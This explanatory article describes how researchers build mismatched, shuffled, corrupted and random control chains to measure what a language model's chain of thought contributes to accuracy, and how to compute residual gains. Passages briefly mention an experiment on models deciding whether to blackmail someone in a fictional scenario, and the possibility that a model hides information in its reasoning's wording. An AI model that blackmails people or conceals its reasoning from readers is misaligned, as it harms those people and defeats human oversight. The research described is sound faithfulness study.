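# Mismatched, shuffled and corrupted reasoning as controls for what a chain of thought contributes

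## What can a chain of reasoning contribute besides its content?

A language model is a program that continues text. It handles text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a few digits, and it produces them one at a time, computing each from all the tokens before it. A model can answer a question at once, or it can first write step-by-step text leading to the answer, called a chain of thought, or chain. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. A model that answers 1854 directly might output two tokens, "185" and "4". With a chain, it might output "185", "6", "minus", "2" and "equals" before "185" and "4".

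Models often answer more accurately with a chain of thought than without one, especially in mathematics and logic. To find out why, researchers replace the chain with reasoning about another problem, shuffle its steps or words, insert wrong numbers, or substitute random tokens, and then measure how much of the improvement remains. These altered chains serve as controls, roughly like those in a medical trial. They are meant to separate the effect of the chain's content from the effects of everything else that comes with it.

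One way to get a model to write a chain is few-shot prompting, which puts a few worked examples before the real question in the prompt (the text the model receives). In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) included a chain in each example. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the chain shows that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model is then asked about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. Following the pattern, it writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. In the same illustration, a model given examples with only questions and answers replies 27.

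Fine-tuning, unlike few-shot prompting, changes the model itself. Developers train an existing model further on a chosen set of examples, which adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes standard fine-tuning as using pairs of a problem and a solution, while training for reasoning uses triples of a problem, a chain of intermediate tokens and a solution. The chain in such a triple is a training trace.

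*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes how chains of thought moved from prompts into training. In an early method, STaR, a model writes chains, and developers fine-tune it on those that end in a correct answer. Later systems learn from rewards. The model DeepSeek-R1-Zero earned rewards for correct answers and proper output format, and these did not directly depend on what the chain said. That procedure therefore does not guarantee that the right answer comes from the chain's content.

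### Four rival sources of the gain

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Semantics* that the improvement from chains of thought is well known but the reasons for it are less clear. A chain makes statements about the problem, contains certain words, has a recognisable style, and takes up space. Deleting it removes all of these together, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show which of them contributed. *Why2Speak* (2026) makes the same point about cutting a chain short, because comparing the shortened chain with the full one doesn't separate dependence on the content from dependence on having a stretch of reasoning at all.

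**Problem-specific content** is what a chain says about the question at hand, such as its quantities, intermediate results and conclusions. Once the apple chain contains "23 − 20 = 3", the model only has to add 6 to 3 instead of solving the whole problem at once. According to *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026), this works because each token the model produces joins the text from which it computes the next ones, so a written result serves as memory for later steps. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, call this account the semantic-trace hypothesis. It is the usual explanation of what a chain does, and the three other candidates are ways it could be wrong or incomplete.

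**Useful words** might help even without an argument connecting them. One question in Wei and colleagues' examples is whether a pear would sink in water. The chain gives the density of a pear, states that this is less than the density of water, and concludes that the pear would float. The scrambled version "water float less pear density" contains no reasoning, but its words still hint at the right answer. They may also help the model recall relevant facts from training. Wei and colleagues considered the possibility that this is mainly how a chain helps, in which case mentioning density could matter more than the inference from it. Useful words are hard to separate from content, though, because "float" nearly gives the answer away, as does the "9" in a scrambled apple chain.

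**Format and style** are the features that make work look careful, such as short declarative steps, equations on their own lines and a closing "so the answer is". Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) hypothesize in a footnote to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that stylistic features might lead the model to imitate a more cautious or thoughtful author, and so to give better answers, even if the chain does not reflect how the model gets them. This is plausible because models learn from text by both careful and careless people, and careful-looking text is more often followed by a right answer. *Mid-Think* (2026) gives a one-word example of a style cue, the opening "Okay", which triggers the longer reasoning mode in some models. The word contains no information about the problem, but any benefit may come from the long chain the model writes after it, so even here style and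 content are hard to separate.

**Extra length or computation** is the least intuitive of the four. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation, called a forward pass, for each token. If it must answer right after the question, it has only the passes over the prompt. Any text in between adds more, regardless of its content. Wang and Reid call this the forward-pass-computation hypothesis. The simplest example is a row of dots. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) examines whether chains help because they break a problem into steps or simply because they add forward passes, and *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) puts dots, numbers or letters between the question and the word "Answer:". *The Curse of CoT* (2025) replaces the reasoning with longer text by having the model count down to one or recite fourteen lines of a Shakespeare sonnet before it answers.

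Dots can't do everything that a chain can, even in principle. The computation at each dot may leave information inside the model that later positions can use, but the dot itself records no result. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* therefore makes its case for dots on problems that split into parts a model can work on in parallel. In the apple problem, by contrast, the second sum needs the result of the first, which a chain can write down.

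Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, note that inserted text can also alter a model's next token by changing the length of the context and the position of things in it, apart from any information the text carries. A sonnet used as filler, for example, moves the question further from the answer. Filler can't add length alone, because it has to consist of some text. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares 17 types of filler, including Fibonacci numbers and the names of animals, fruits and colours. None of these is relevant to the task, but a list of numbers looks more like arithmetic than a list of fruits does.

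The four sources can act together. Most of a chain's benefit could come from content, some from extra computation and a little from style, and the shares could differ between a hard algebra problem and a simple question about pears. The sources can also overlap. Lanham and colleagues consider the possibility that a model encodes useful information in its punctuation or choice of words, in which case the style would carry content that a human reader would miss.

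### Format priming and the placebo

Format priming is a change in accuracy caused by the look or style of reasoning, regardless of what the reasoning says about the problem. Measuring it requires text that looks like reasoning but has no content about the problem. A mismatched chain provides this because it is a genuine chain taken from a different problem, called the donor problem. For example, if the chain about Roger's tennis balls follows the question about apples, the model gets complete sentences, correct arithmetic and a firm conclusion, none of it about apples.

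Drug trials face a similar problem. Patients who take a new pill may get better because of the drug, but also because they expected to, because someone was looking after them, or because the illness was passing anyway. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance document *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) describes the standard remedy, in which one group takes the drug and another takes an identical-looking treatment without it. The other influences are common to both groups, so a difference between their outcomes can be attributed to the drug itself. The document also describes trials in which the comparison group gets no treatment.

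In language-model experiments, the problem's own chain corresponds to the drug, the mismatched chain to the placebo, and the no-reasoning baseline (accuracy when the model answers without a chain) to the untreated group. If the model does better on the apple problem with that problem's chain than with Roger's, the format the two chains share can't explain the difference. Any improvement from Roger's chain over the baseline can't come from facts about apples, because his chain contains none. The residual gain is accuracy under a control, such as Roger's chain, minus the no-reasoning baseline.

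Both comparisons are needed. *‘Placebo’ is a misnomer in clinical care* argues that improvement within a placebo group proves nothing about the placebo, because causal claims rest on contrasts between groups. Similarly, 60% accuracy with a mismatched chain means little without a measurement of accuracy without the chain. İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, requires both comparisons when testing whether error messages help a model repair its own code. The real error information must beat both a baseline without it and a placebo of the same form, which either lacks the relevant content or carries the errors of a different task. If it beats only the baseline, İşcan does not credit the improvement to its content.

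Experiments on models have an advantage over drug trials because the same model can answer the same question under every condition, with no memory of earlier attempts. In a drug trial, each patient takes either the drug or the placebo, so researchers have to compare different people.

However, a gain that remains with a mismatched chain does not by itself establish format priming. Roger's chain could also help through its length, or through words such as "started" and "each" that suit many arithmetic problems. Researchers therefore also use other controls, such as a random-token chain, which consists of randomly drawn tokens and matches the original in length, or a shuffled chain, which has the original's words in random order.

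The analogy fails in one important respect, because a placebo is supposed to be inert and a wrong chain need not be. Placebos can have unpleasant effects, but *What trial participants need to be told about placebo effects* typically links these to patients' expectations, for instance after a warning about side effects, and not to anything in the pill. Roger's chain, by contrast, can itself influence the answer. It ends in 11, and a model that must answer immediately may simply repeat 11 for the apples. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a similar case with a worked example in the prompt. The example split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with sums near 18, to make two numbers as close as possible. The new question used the same digits but asked about divisibility by 22. The model carried over the sums of 18 instead of working from the requirements for divisibility by 22, which are an even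 last digit and an alternating sum (the digits added and subtracted in turn) that is a multiple of 11.

A mismatched chain can show a residual gain of zero even when its format helps. For example, the format might raise the score by five percentage points while the wrong content lowers it by five. A negative residual gain is just as ambiguous, because the harm from wrong content could outweigh some benefit from format.

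Mismatched chains are also easier to detect than placebos. In a drug trial, the placebo looks like the drug, and usually neither patient nor doctor knows who got which. But a model can distinguish a chain about tennis balls from one about apples by the words. It may learn in training to disregard text that is plainly off the subject, and the control would then understate the effect the format can have.

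### Three places to replace a chain

Researchers can replace a chain of reasoning in a prompt's worked examples, in the text a model reads just before it answers, or in its training data. The same substitute chain can be used in all three places, but the experiments test different things.

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, altered the chains in the worked examples but let the model write its own reasoning for each new question. An altered example might pair Roger's question with a chain about someone's chocolates. When the apple question comes, the model can still write 23 − 20 = 3 and base its answer on that problem-specific content. The experiment therefore tests what the examples contribute. Wang and colleagues raise the possibility that examples mainly specify a format, which the model fills using abilities it already has. If so, the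 format helps by leading the model to produce relevant content, and the experiment doesn't show that content is unimportant.

When researchers replace the chain between the question and the answer, the model reads the reasoning but doesn't write it. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, take a finished chain, change its wording or order, and ask for the answer. This separates the effect of the text from the effect of writing it. The separation is cleanest with a forced answer, in which the model must answer immediately after the supplied chain, without further reasoning. Ballon and colleagues, for example, let the model produce only one token, the letter of a multiple-choice option. In a free continuation, the model may add its own reasoning after the supplied chain, so it can notice that the tennis balls are irrelevant and start again.

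Wang and Reid object that when a model is forced to answer from a supplied rewrite, the text is not what the model would have produced, and its strangeness could affect accuracy independently of its content. The objection applies more strongly to scrambled words, because a poor score might mean either that the model needed the order of the steps or that the strangeness of the text lowered its accuracy.

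A model trained on altered chains learns to write them itself. Valmeekam and colleagues trained models to find paths through mazes. For some models, they swapped the training traces between problems, so that each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze. At test time, such a model gets a new maze, writes its own trace in the style it has learned, and then gives its path. Because its weights were trained on these traces, the model may have learned to ignore their content, or to use the tokens in a way unrelated to their apparent meaning. Kambhampati and colleagues speculate that intermediate tokens act as a scaffold that helps a model fit the solutions.

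What the model could do before training on the traces also matters. The maze models were trained from scratch, so they had no earlier skill to fall back on. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned a model that had already learned from a great deal of other text, and damaged traces may leave much of that learning intact. A mismatched chain could therefore mislead a model that first sees it just before answering but do little damage to one that has trained on thousands like it, and the two results would not contradict each other.

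## How are the control chains built, and what does each leave intact?

Suppose a model is asked how many rolls remain when a baker has 4 trays of 6 rolls and sells 9. Its chain might have three steps and 27 words, counting every number or symbol between spaces as a word. The table shows that chain and how each control alters it. The mismatched chain comes from a donor problem about a library that has 5 shelves of 8 books and lends out 12.

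| Version | Text between the question and the answer |
|---|---|
| Original chain | 4 trays of 6 rolls make 4 × 6 = 24 rolls. The baker sells 9, so 24 − 9 = 15 remain. The answer is 15. |
| Mismatched | 5 shelves of 8 books make 5 × 8 = 40 books. The library lends 12, so 40 − 12 = 28 remain. The answer is 28. |
| Steps shuffled | The baker sells 9, so 24 − 9 = 15 remain. The answer is 15. 4 trays of 6 rolls make 4 × 6 = 24 rolls. |
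| Words shuffled | remain. 6 = The 24 of 15. baker rolls. − 9 trays answer 4 so 15 × make is sells 24 9, rolls 6 The = 4 |
| Tokens shuffled | 5 ays . 4 is = 2 rolls 9 , tr 1 The 6 − . remain 4 baker 2 make 5 × sells 4 of = so 9 . 6 rolls answer 1 The 4 |
| Numbers corrupted | 5 trays of 7 rolls make 5 × 7 = 25 rolls. The baker sells 10, so 25 − 10 = 16 remain. The answer is 16. |
| Random words | are drawn from the chain itself, for example: = 9 rolls. 4 of 24 The 6 make × 9 4 remain. The = 24 sells 6 4 rolls is 9, so = 24 6 baker |
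| Random tokens | acre ); Tibet ński 07 render été queue … (36 tokens in all) |
| No chain | (nothing) |

The token versions assume that the model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, separates digits and splits "trays" into "tr" and "ays". Tokenizers differ, so the same procedure scrambles the chain differently for different models.

### The mismatched chain

Ballon and colleagues build their mismatched chains roughly as follows:

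1. Collect a finished chain for every problem in the test set.
2. For each problem, list the other problems whose chains are at least as long, counted in tokens.
3. Draw one of these at random as the donor.
4. Keep the beginning of the donor's chain, up to the token count of the original, and discard the rest.
5. Insert the result where the original chain would stand.

Truncation matches the lengths but can damage the format. The library chain is two tokens longer than the bakery chain, because 12 has one more digit than 9 and occurs twice. Cutting it to length removes the final "8" and the full stop, which leaves "The answer is 2". When a donor is much longer, the cut removes its conclusion, so the mismatched chain stops partway through its reasoning while the original ends in an answer.

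Applied strictly, the length rule leaves the longest chain without a donor. Ballon and colleagues found that longer chains went with lower accuracy, probably because models write more on hard questions, so the rule also tends to select donors from those questions.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, also assign donors at random, from the same dataset or a different one. They keep the first 10%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the donor's chain. This varies how far the irrelevant reasoning has progressed, but doesn't match its length to the original chain's.

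A random donor can come from an unrelated subject. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a question about a polynomial is paired with reasoning about photosynthesis. A donor from the same subject is a stricter comparison because it keeps more of the vocabulary. Researchers can also match donors by how much work the problem takes. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* uses school-style mathematics problems generated by a program, and in one condition gives each problem a training trace from another problem with the same number of operations.

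A drawback of close matching is that the library and bakery problems are both solved by multiplying and then subtracting. If the library chain helps, the model may have picked up a useful method as well as a format. A photosynthesis chain contains no such method, but it also looks less like arithmetic. It makes sense to use both kinds of donor and compare the results.

Whatever the donor, no problem may keep its own chain. Randomly shuffling the chains doesn't ensure this, because on average one problem gets its own chain back, however large the set. A reassignment in which no problem gets its own chain back is called a derangement. An easy way to make one is to put the problems in random order and give each the chain of the next, with the last taking the chain of the first.

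*Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning* (2026) uses a derangement in training data for computer-aided design, giving each program another program's header. Each header still appears as often as before, and only the pairing changes. Drawing a donor chain separately for each problem doesn't guarantee this, because some chains may appear several times and others never.

Each mismatched chain must come from a different problem, not just be a different chain. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, collected ten chains for each of 30 competition problems. A random shuffle that only prevented chains from staying in place would still replace about 3% of those 300 chains with another chain from the same problem.

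A control chain can also keep the style of reasoning without a donor. Yang and colleagues wrote 15 passages from stock phrases, such as "Let me break this down step by step", with no information about any problem. These passages avoid the misleading numbers of a mismatched chain, but they preserve less of the format because they contain no worked arithmetic.

### Shuffled chains

One recipe covers all three shuffles, which differ in the size of the pieces:

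1. Cut the chain into pieces. For a step shuffle, cut at the ends of sentences or lines. For a word shuffle, cut at the spaces. For a token shuffle, use the model's own tokens.
2. Leave any markers that open or close the model's reasoning where they are.
3. Put the pieces in random order, and draw again if the original order comes back.
4. Join the pieces and insert them where the original chain would stand.

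Chen and colleagues also shuffle the words within each line while leaving the lines in order. Wang and Wei cut the chain into blocks of a few consecutive words and shuffle the blocks, keeping the word order within each block. The bakery chain makes nine blocks of three words. "4 × 6" and "answer is 15." stay intact, but "− 9 =" is separated from both the 24 and the 15. Longer blocks preserve more of the original phrases.

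A shuffle can also cover only part of a chain. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* merges a share of the opening sentences into one scrambled block of tokens and leaves the later sentences readable. Because it scrambles whole sentences, the share of tokens scrambled can differ from the nominal share, and the 10% setting scrambles 21% of the tokens on average.

### Corrupted numbers, random text and no chain

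Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, corrupts steps by raising numbers by one, swapping operators such as × and ÷, and exchanging words such as "plus" and "minus". A version that changes only numbers works like this:

1. Choose the steps to corrupt.
2. Raise each number in them by one, and leave the other words and the sentence structure alone.
3. Decide separately whether to change, remove or keep the stated answer.
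4. Check that the correct answer has not survived somewhere else.

The last check matters even in the bakery chain. Raising both numbers in a subtraction by one leaves their difference unchanged, so the corrupted expression "25 − 10" still equals 15. A model that ignores the stated result and does the subtraction itself still gets the right answer. For one synthetic set of problems, Garcia had a language model write the wrong steps, then checked by hand that they read naturally and did not reveal the correct answer.

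Chen and colleagues mask the numbers instead of making them wrong, replacing every digit with a black square so that "4 × 6 = 24" becomes "■ × ■ = ■■". A mask only withholds information, but a wrong number can also mislead the model, so the two controls may lower accuracy for different reasons.

For random words, Chen and colleagues draw from the word frequencies of the reasoning itself:

1. Count how often each word occurs in the original chain.
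2. At each position, draw a word with a probability proportional to its count, allowing repeats.
3. Stop at the original number of words.

This resembles a word shuffle, but it drops some words. In a long chain, a word that occurs once has about a 37% chance of being left out. The number 15 appears twice in the bakery chain, once with a full stop attached, and would be missing from about one draw in eight.

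Random-token chains are simpler:

1. Count the tokens in the original chain.
2. Draw the same number from the model's whole vocabulary, with every token equally likely.
3. Exclude special tokens, such as the marker that ends the reasoning, because one of these could cut the text short.

The no-chain condition needs some care too:

1. Open the model's reasoning section and close it at once, with nothing inside.
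2. Ask for the answer in the same way as in the other conditions.

Garcia recommends checking that the original chain clearly beats this baseline before interpreting the results of any corruption. A model that can answer from the question alone may stay accurate with a corrupted chain because it never needed the chain.

### What each control preserves

The next table compares each control with the original chain. "Donor's" means that the words or steps are in a sensible order, but one that comes from the other problem.

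| Control | Length | Style | Topic | Word inventory | Local word order | Step order | Correct numbers | Stated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched | Yes | Yes, unless cut short | Only with a similar donor | No | Donor's | Donor's | No | No, barring coincidence |
| Steps shuffled | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Words shuffled | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Number only |
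| Tokens shuffled | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Numbers corrupted | Nearly | Yes | Yes | Except numbers | Yes | Yes | No | No, if also changed |
| Random words | Yes | No | Mostly | Partly | No | No | By chance | By chance |
| Random tokens | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| No chain | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Shuffling the steps of a chain tests whether their order matters. The step-shuffled bakery chain still contains 24, 15 and the complete statement "24 − 9 = 15". If a model answers as well with it as with the original, the model did not need the original order, but it may have relied entirely on the content. Good performance with shuffled steps is therefore no evidence of format priming. A mismatched chain can test for that because it keeps the format but removes this content.

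Word and token shuffles isolate the effect of order less cleanly. A word shuffle keeps every number but destroys the statements that connect them, so it removes some content along with the order. A token shuffle can also break up words and numbers. If accuracy then collapses, the model may have needed those words and numbers intact without needing their original order.

Shuffling the words in a chain preserves the number of words but may slightly change the number of tokens. Ballon and colleagues note a similar change when they pass a chain to a model with a different tokenizer.

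### Construction errors

**Answer collisions** occur when the donor problem has the same answer as the test problem. If each of four options is correct equally often, about one donor in four will share the test problem's answer. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, so this would affect about 50 of them. A model that copied the letter from a complete mismatched chain would get those questions right, and the residual gain would include them.

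Excluding donors that have the same answer as the target question creates the opposite problem, because a model that copies the donor's answer would then score 0%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Keeping these donors and reporting accuracy separately for same-answer and different-answer donors is more informative.

Collisions are rarer with numerical answers, but their rate still depends on how the answers are distributed. The problems in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* have answers from 0 to 22, and always answering 0 gives about 15% accuracy. Two randomly chosen problems therefore share an answer at least 5% of the time, compared with about 4.3% if all 23 answers were equally common.

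**A stated answer left in the chain** can invalidate a corruption test. If a researcher changes the bakery chain's calculations but leaves "The answer is 15" at the end, the model can simply copy it. Garcia found that smaller models often do this. Deleting that line isn't enough, because "24 − 9 = 15" also contains the answer. One of Chen and colleagues' example chains states its answer, 70, seven times as the model checks its work.

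Masking every 15 is more thorough, but the model can still recover the answer from "24 − 9 = ■" with one subtraction. An automatic search can also make mistakes, such as matching the 15 inside 150. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for the correct answer as a separate number in mathematics chains. For multiple-choice and logic problems, where string matching is unreliable, it uses a language model to detect the answer.

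**Poor splitting** can make a step shuffle weaker or stronger than it appears. If the bakery chain is all on one line, a program that splits at line breaks finds one piece and changes nothing. A program that splits at every full stop could break a decimal such as 3.5 in two. Even with correct splitting, a random shuffle of three steps has a one in six chance of keeping the original order, so short chains need a check that the order changed. If the lines of a long chain contain whole arguments, shuffling them leaves most of the reasoning intact.

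Wang and Reid object to supplied rewrites out of concern about **unfamiliar text**. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call an edit off-policy if the model would not plausibly have written it at that point. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar ideas into the reasoning of models that were deciding whether to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. Sentences written by hand or taken from other chains had no effect on the nearby reasoning in about a quarter of cases, compared with 11% for sentences the model itself generated in context. Artificial edits can therefore understate the effect of a chain's content.

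A mismatched chain is also off-policy by this definition, because a model asked about rolls is very unlikely to start writing about library books. Researchers can't fix this by asking the model to write a more natural version, but they can train a separate control model on mismatched text so that such text is no longer unusual for it. *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning* does this with its headers.

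Even a harmless-looking replacement sentence can distort the results. When Garcia replaced the stated answer with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", two models gave answers with the wrong sign on 58 and 94 of 100 problems, although the remaining steps had not yet been corrupted. Using a plainer sentence, which said that the calculation above gives the result, removed most of the effect. A replacement sentence therefore needs to be tested on an otherwise intact chain.

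### Forced answer and free continuation

After inserting the control chain, the researcher must decide what the model may do next. Ballon and colleagues force an answer by adding a sentence saying that the user has limited time and then closing the reasoning section. Closing the section without that sentence gave similar results. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) also asks for an immediate choice among four options, and measures the probability the model assigns to each letter.

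A model can continue reasoning in its visible reply after the reasoning section is closed. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues begin the reply with "Thus, the answer is", so that the answer must come next. For multiple-choice questions, limiting the reply to one token has the same effect.

A forced answer mainly tests what the model can extract from the supplied text, although the model can also use the question and its own internal computation. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) argues that an abrupt request for an answer is unfamiliar to a model in the middle of a chain, so the model can answer wrongly even after making useful progress. The problem shrinks towards the end of a chain, where an answer is the natural next step. A mismatched chain cut off halfway is therefore at a disadvantage compared with a complete original, regardless of its content.

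For a free continuation, the researcher leaves the reasoning section open. Suppose the supplied bakery chain ends with "4 × 6 = 26". The model might continue with 26 − 9 = 17 and carry the error into its answer. It might also correct the product to 24, or reach 15 without mentioning the error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes these three outcomes and reports explicit correction in 27% of its altered chains. It also warns that asking for the answer in a separate message lets the model solve the problem again from the question.

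Models can recover from a mismatched chain in similar ways. Yang and colleagues examined 30 cases in which a large model answered correctly after reading the first tenth of an irrelevant chain. In 16, the model identified the reasoning as being about another question. In 9, it solved the problem in its reply after the reasoning ended, and in the other 5 it was right by chance. In 28 of 30 failures, it continued in the style of the irrelevant chain.

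*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) uses free continuation to measure how well a model recovers from a disruption, which matters in practice. It inserts random characters, unrelated Wikipedia text or the start of an unrelated chain, among other things, and then lets the same model resume its reasoning. This method is a poor measure of what the inserted text contributes, because the model can replace that text with its own reasoning.

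The choice also determines the baseline. With an empty chain, one model in Chen and colleagues' tests solved 46% of the competition problems when it could write freely and none when it had to answer at once. Subtracting a forced baseline from a free-continuation score would therefore attribute the model's later reasoning to the control chain. Yang and colleagues instead compare their free continuations with the model's normal performance when reasoning from scratch. This difference measures how much the irrelevant chain hurts or helps a model that can still reason, not the residual gain over no reasoning.

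## How is the gain from reasoning divided using the controls?

Three accuracies are enough to calculate how much of a chain's benefit survives under a control, provided that the model answers in the same way each time. Let A(full) be accuracy with the original chain, A(none) the no-reasoning baseline, and A(control) accuracy with a control chain. Then:

- total gain = A(full) − A(none)
- residual gain = A(control) − A(none)
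- residual share = residual gain ÷ total gain

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Chain supplied | Accuracy (%) | Gain over no chain (points) | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 40 | 100% |
| Steps shuffled | 78 | 38 | 95% |
| Words shuffled | 60 | 20 | 50% |
| Random tokens | 41 | 1 | 2.5% |
| None | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| Mismatched | 34 | −6 | −15% |

A residual share is negative when the model does worse with the control than with no chain, as it does here with the mismatched chain, and exceeds 100% when the model does better with the control than with the original chain.

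### Share of performance and share of gain

In the example, the model scores 80 with the original chain, 60 with shuffled words and 40 with no chain. Shuffling the words keeps 75% of performance but only 50% of the gain. Deleting the chain still keeps 50% of performance, because the model can answer some questions without it. "Keeps 80% of performance" would mean a score of 64 and a residual share of 60%, while "keeps 80% of the gain" would mean a score of 72. The first phrase becomes more misleading as the score without a chain rises. If that score were 64, deleting the chain would keep 80% of performance and none of the gain.

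The difference is large in real data too. In one of Wang and Wei's set-ups, a model scored 49.9% without a chain, 84.2% with the full chain and 69.6% with its words shuffled. The shuffled chain kept 83% of the performance but 57% of the gain. (Their own gap-recovery statistic is a different ratio, which starts from the shuffled-word score instead of the no-chain score.)

Shares become unstable when the total gain is small. If a chain raises accuracy from 90 to 91 and a control happens to score 92, the residual share is 200%. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) handles this problem for a different gain, the improvement after reinforcement learning. Its main estimate includes only comparisons with a clearly positive gain, and adds up the gains before dividing. If one test has a total gain of 40 and a residual gain of 20, and another has a total gain of 1 and a residual gain of 2, the two shares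 average 125%, but the pooled share is 22 ÷ 41, or 54%.

Lyu's results also show how much a gain can depend on which answer formats the scoring program accepts. On 500 science questions, training raised measured accuracy by 30.6 points when the program counted only boxed answers. For the same outputs, the rise was 9.8 points when it also counted answers in ordinary text. A mismatched chain that ends in a boxed answer might similarly lead the model to box its own answer, which would produce a residual gain even if the answers were no better.

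Formatting can also distort the total gain. Ballon and colleagues found that 27% of the chains written by Qwen3-8B contained the box markup, and that the model then tended to choose option A regardless of the question. This lowered its accuracy with the original chain and therefore the total gain, which makes every positive residual share look larger.

### Why the shares need not add up

The four control shares in the invented example add up to 132.5% because they overlap. A chain with shuffled steps still has all the words of a word-shuffled chain, so its 95% already includes most or all of the word-shuffled chain's 50%.

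One way to avoid double counting is to order the controls by how much of the original chain they preserve and take the difference between each one and the next. Random tokens add 1 point over no chain, the chain's own words in shuffled order add another 19, restoring the word order within each step adds 18, and restoring the order of the steps adds 2, for a total gain of 40. The mismatched chain doesn't fit into this sequence because it has a sensible order but the wrong content.

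The ladder's sums are right, but its rungs could have come in another order, and that can change the result completely. Chen and colleagues provide an example from their 30 competition problems, a set called AIME 2025. They deleted the question from the prompt and forced an answer from the chain alone:

| | Lines in order | Lines shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Letters visible | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| Letters masked | 92.8% | 54.0% |

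Masking the letters or shuffling the lines does no damage alone, but doing both lowers the score by 35.3 points. If masking comes first, it appears harmless and shuffling lowers the score by 38.8 points. If shuffling comes first, it appears harmless and masking lowers the score by 37.3. A likely reason is that the model needs either the words or the line order, but not both. A phrase such as "the answer is" marks the final result wherever it appears, and so does a position at the end of the chain.

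Garcia found a milder case with 300 school-level word problems and a small model. Corrupting the reasoning lowered the score by 5 points when the chain ended with the right answer, but by 38 when it ended with a wrong one. Replacing the right final answer with a wrong one lowered the score by 60 points after correct reasoning and by 93 after corrupted reasoning. Making both changes lowered it by 98 points, which is 33 more than the separate drops of 5 and 60 combined, and those 33 points can't be assigned to either change alone.

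Averaging over both orders assigns 21.5 points to the reasoning and 76.5 to the stated answer, which add up to the total of 98. Game theorists call this kind of average a Shapley value. It is a fair way to split a total, but corrupting the reasoning did not lower the score by 21.5 points in either condition.

### Help and harm in the same score

Format priming could have helped even though the mismatched chain in the invented example lost 6 points, just as it could have if the residual gain were zero. The format might have added 5 points while the wrong content took away 11, or added 20 while the content took away 26.

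A positive residual gain is easier to interpret than a negative one. If wrong content can only hurt, the residual gain is a lower limit on the combined benefit of everything else in the mismatched chain, including its length and general vocabulary. A negative lower limit, such as minus six, gives almost no information about that benefit.

Ballon and colleagues sort questions into those the model gets right both with and without the chain, those it gets wrong both times, those it gets right only with the chain, and those it gets right only without it. Even a model's own chain turns some right answers wrong. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, this happened on between 7% and 11% of questions when the models read their full chains, so the total gain is also a net figure.

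In the example, the mismatched chain might gain 5 questions in 100 and lose 11. These counts still don't measure priming and harm exactly. On a question with four options, a model that abandons a wrong answer and picks one of the others at random will be right a third of the time. Random tokens could cause the same lucky changes, so it helps to compare the number of questions gained under the two controls. Priming and harm can also cancel out within a single question, leaving the answer unchanged.

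*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) separates questions by whether a model was right before it read any reasoning. Three models then read partial chains. On questions all three initially got wrong, their recovery rates differed by at most about 1.7 points. On questions all three initially got right, one model was slightly better at keeping the right answer after reading a short opening. Overall accuracy would have combined these two abilities. The same split would help with mismatched chains, since they can help only on questions a model initially got wrong and harm only on those it initially got right.

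### Floors and ceilings

Guessing sets a floor on multiple-choice scores, which affects how far a control can lower accuracy. The floor is 25% on GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, and 10% on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of 12,032 questions with up to ten options each.

Ballon and colleagues' results for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b illustrate the problem. Without a chain of thought, the model scored 40.6% on GPQA Diamond and 42.5% on MMLU-Pro. A mismatched chain lowered these scores by 5.7 and 18.4 points. Pure guessing would have lowered them by about 16 and 33 points. The mismatched chain therefore removed 37% of the model's margin over guessing on GPQA Diamond and 57% on MMLU-Pro, so the difference in guessing scores explains only part of the gap between the two losses.

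When answers are numbers that a model can hardly guess, the floor on accuracy is close to zero. Two of Chen and colleagues' three models already score zero on AIME when forced to answer without a chain of thought, so a mismatched chain can't lower their scores even if it is harmful.

A standard correction for guessing assumes that a model answers some questions without guessing and guesses on the rest. With four options, the invented scores of 80, 60 and 40 would mean that the model answers roughly 73%, 47% and 20% of the questions without guessing. The word-shuffled chain then keeps 64% of performance instead of 75%, but its residual share is still 50%. This is another reason to prefer the share of gain, at least when the guessing rate is the same in every condition.

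If a model already answers a question correctly without a chain, adding one can lower its accuracy but not raise it. When baseline accuracy is 95%, the chain can add at most five points, so it may fail Garcia's check against the baseline.

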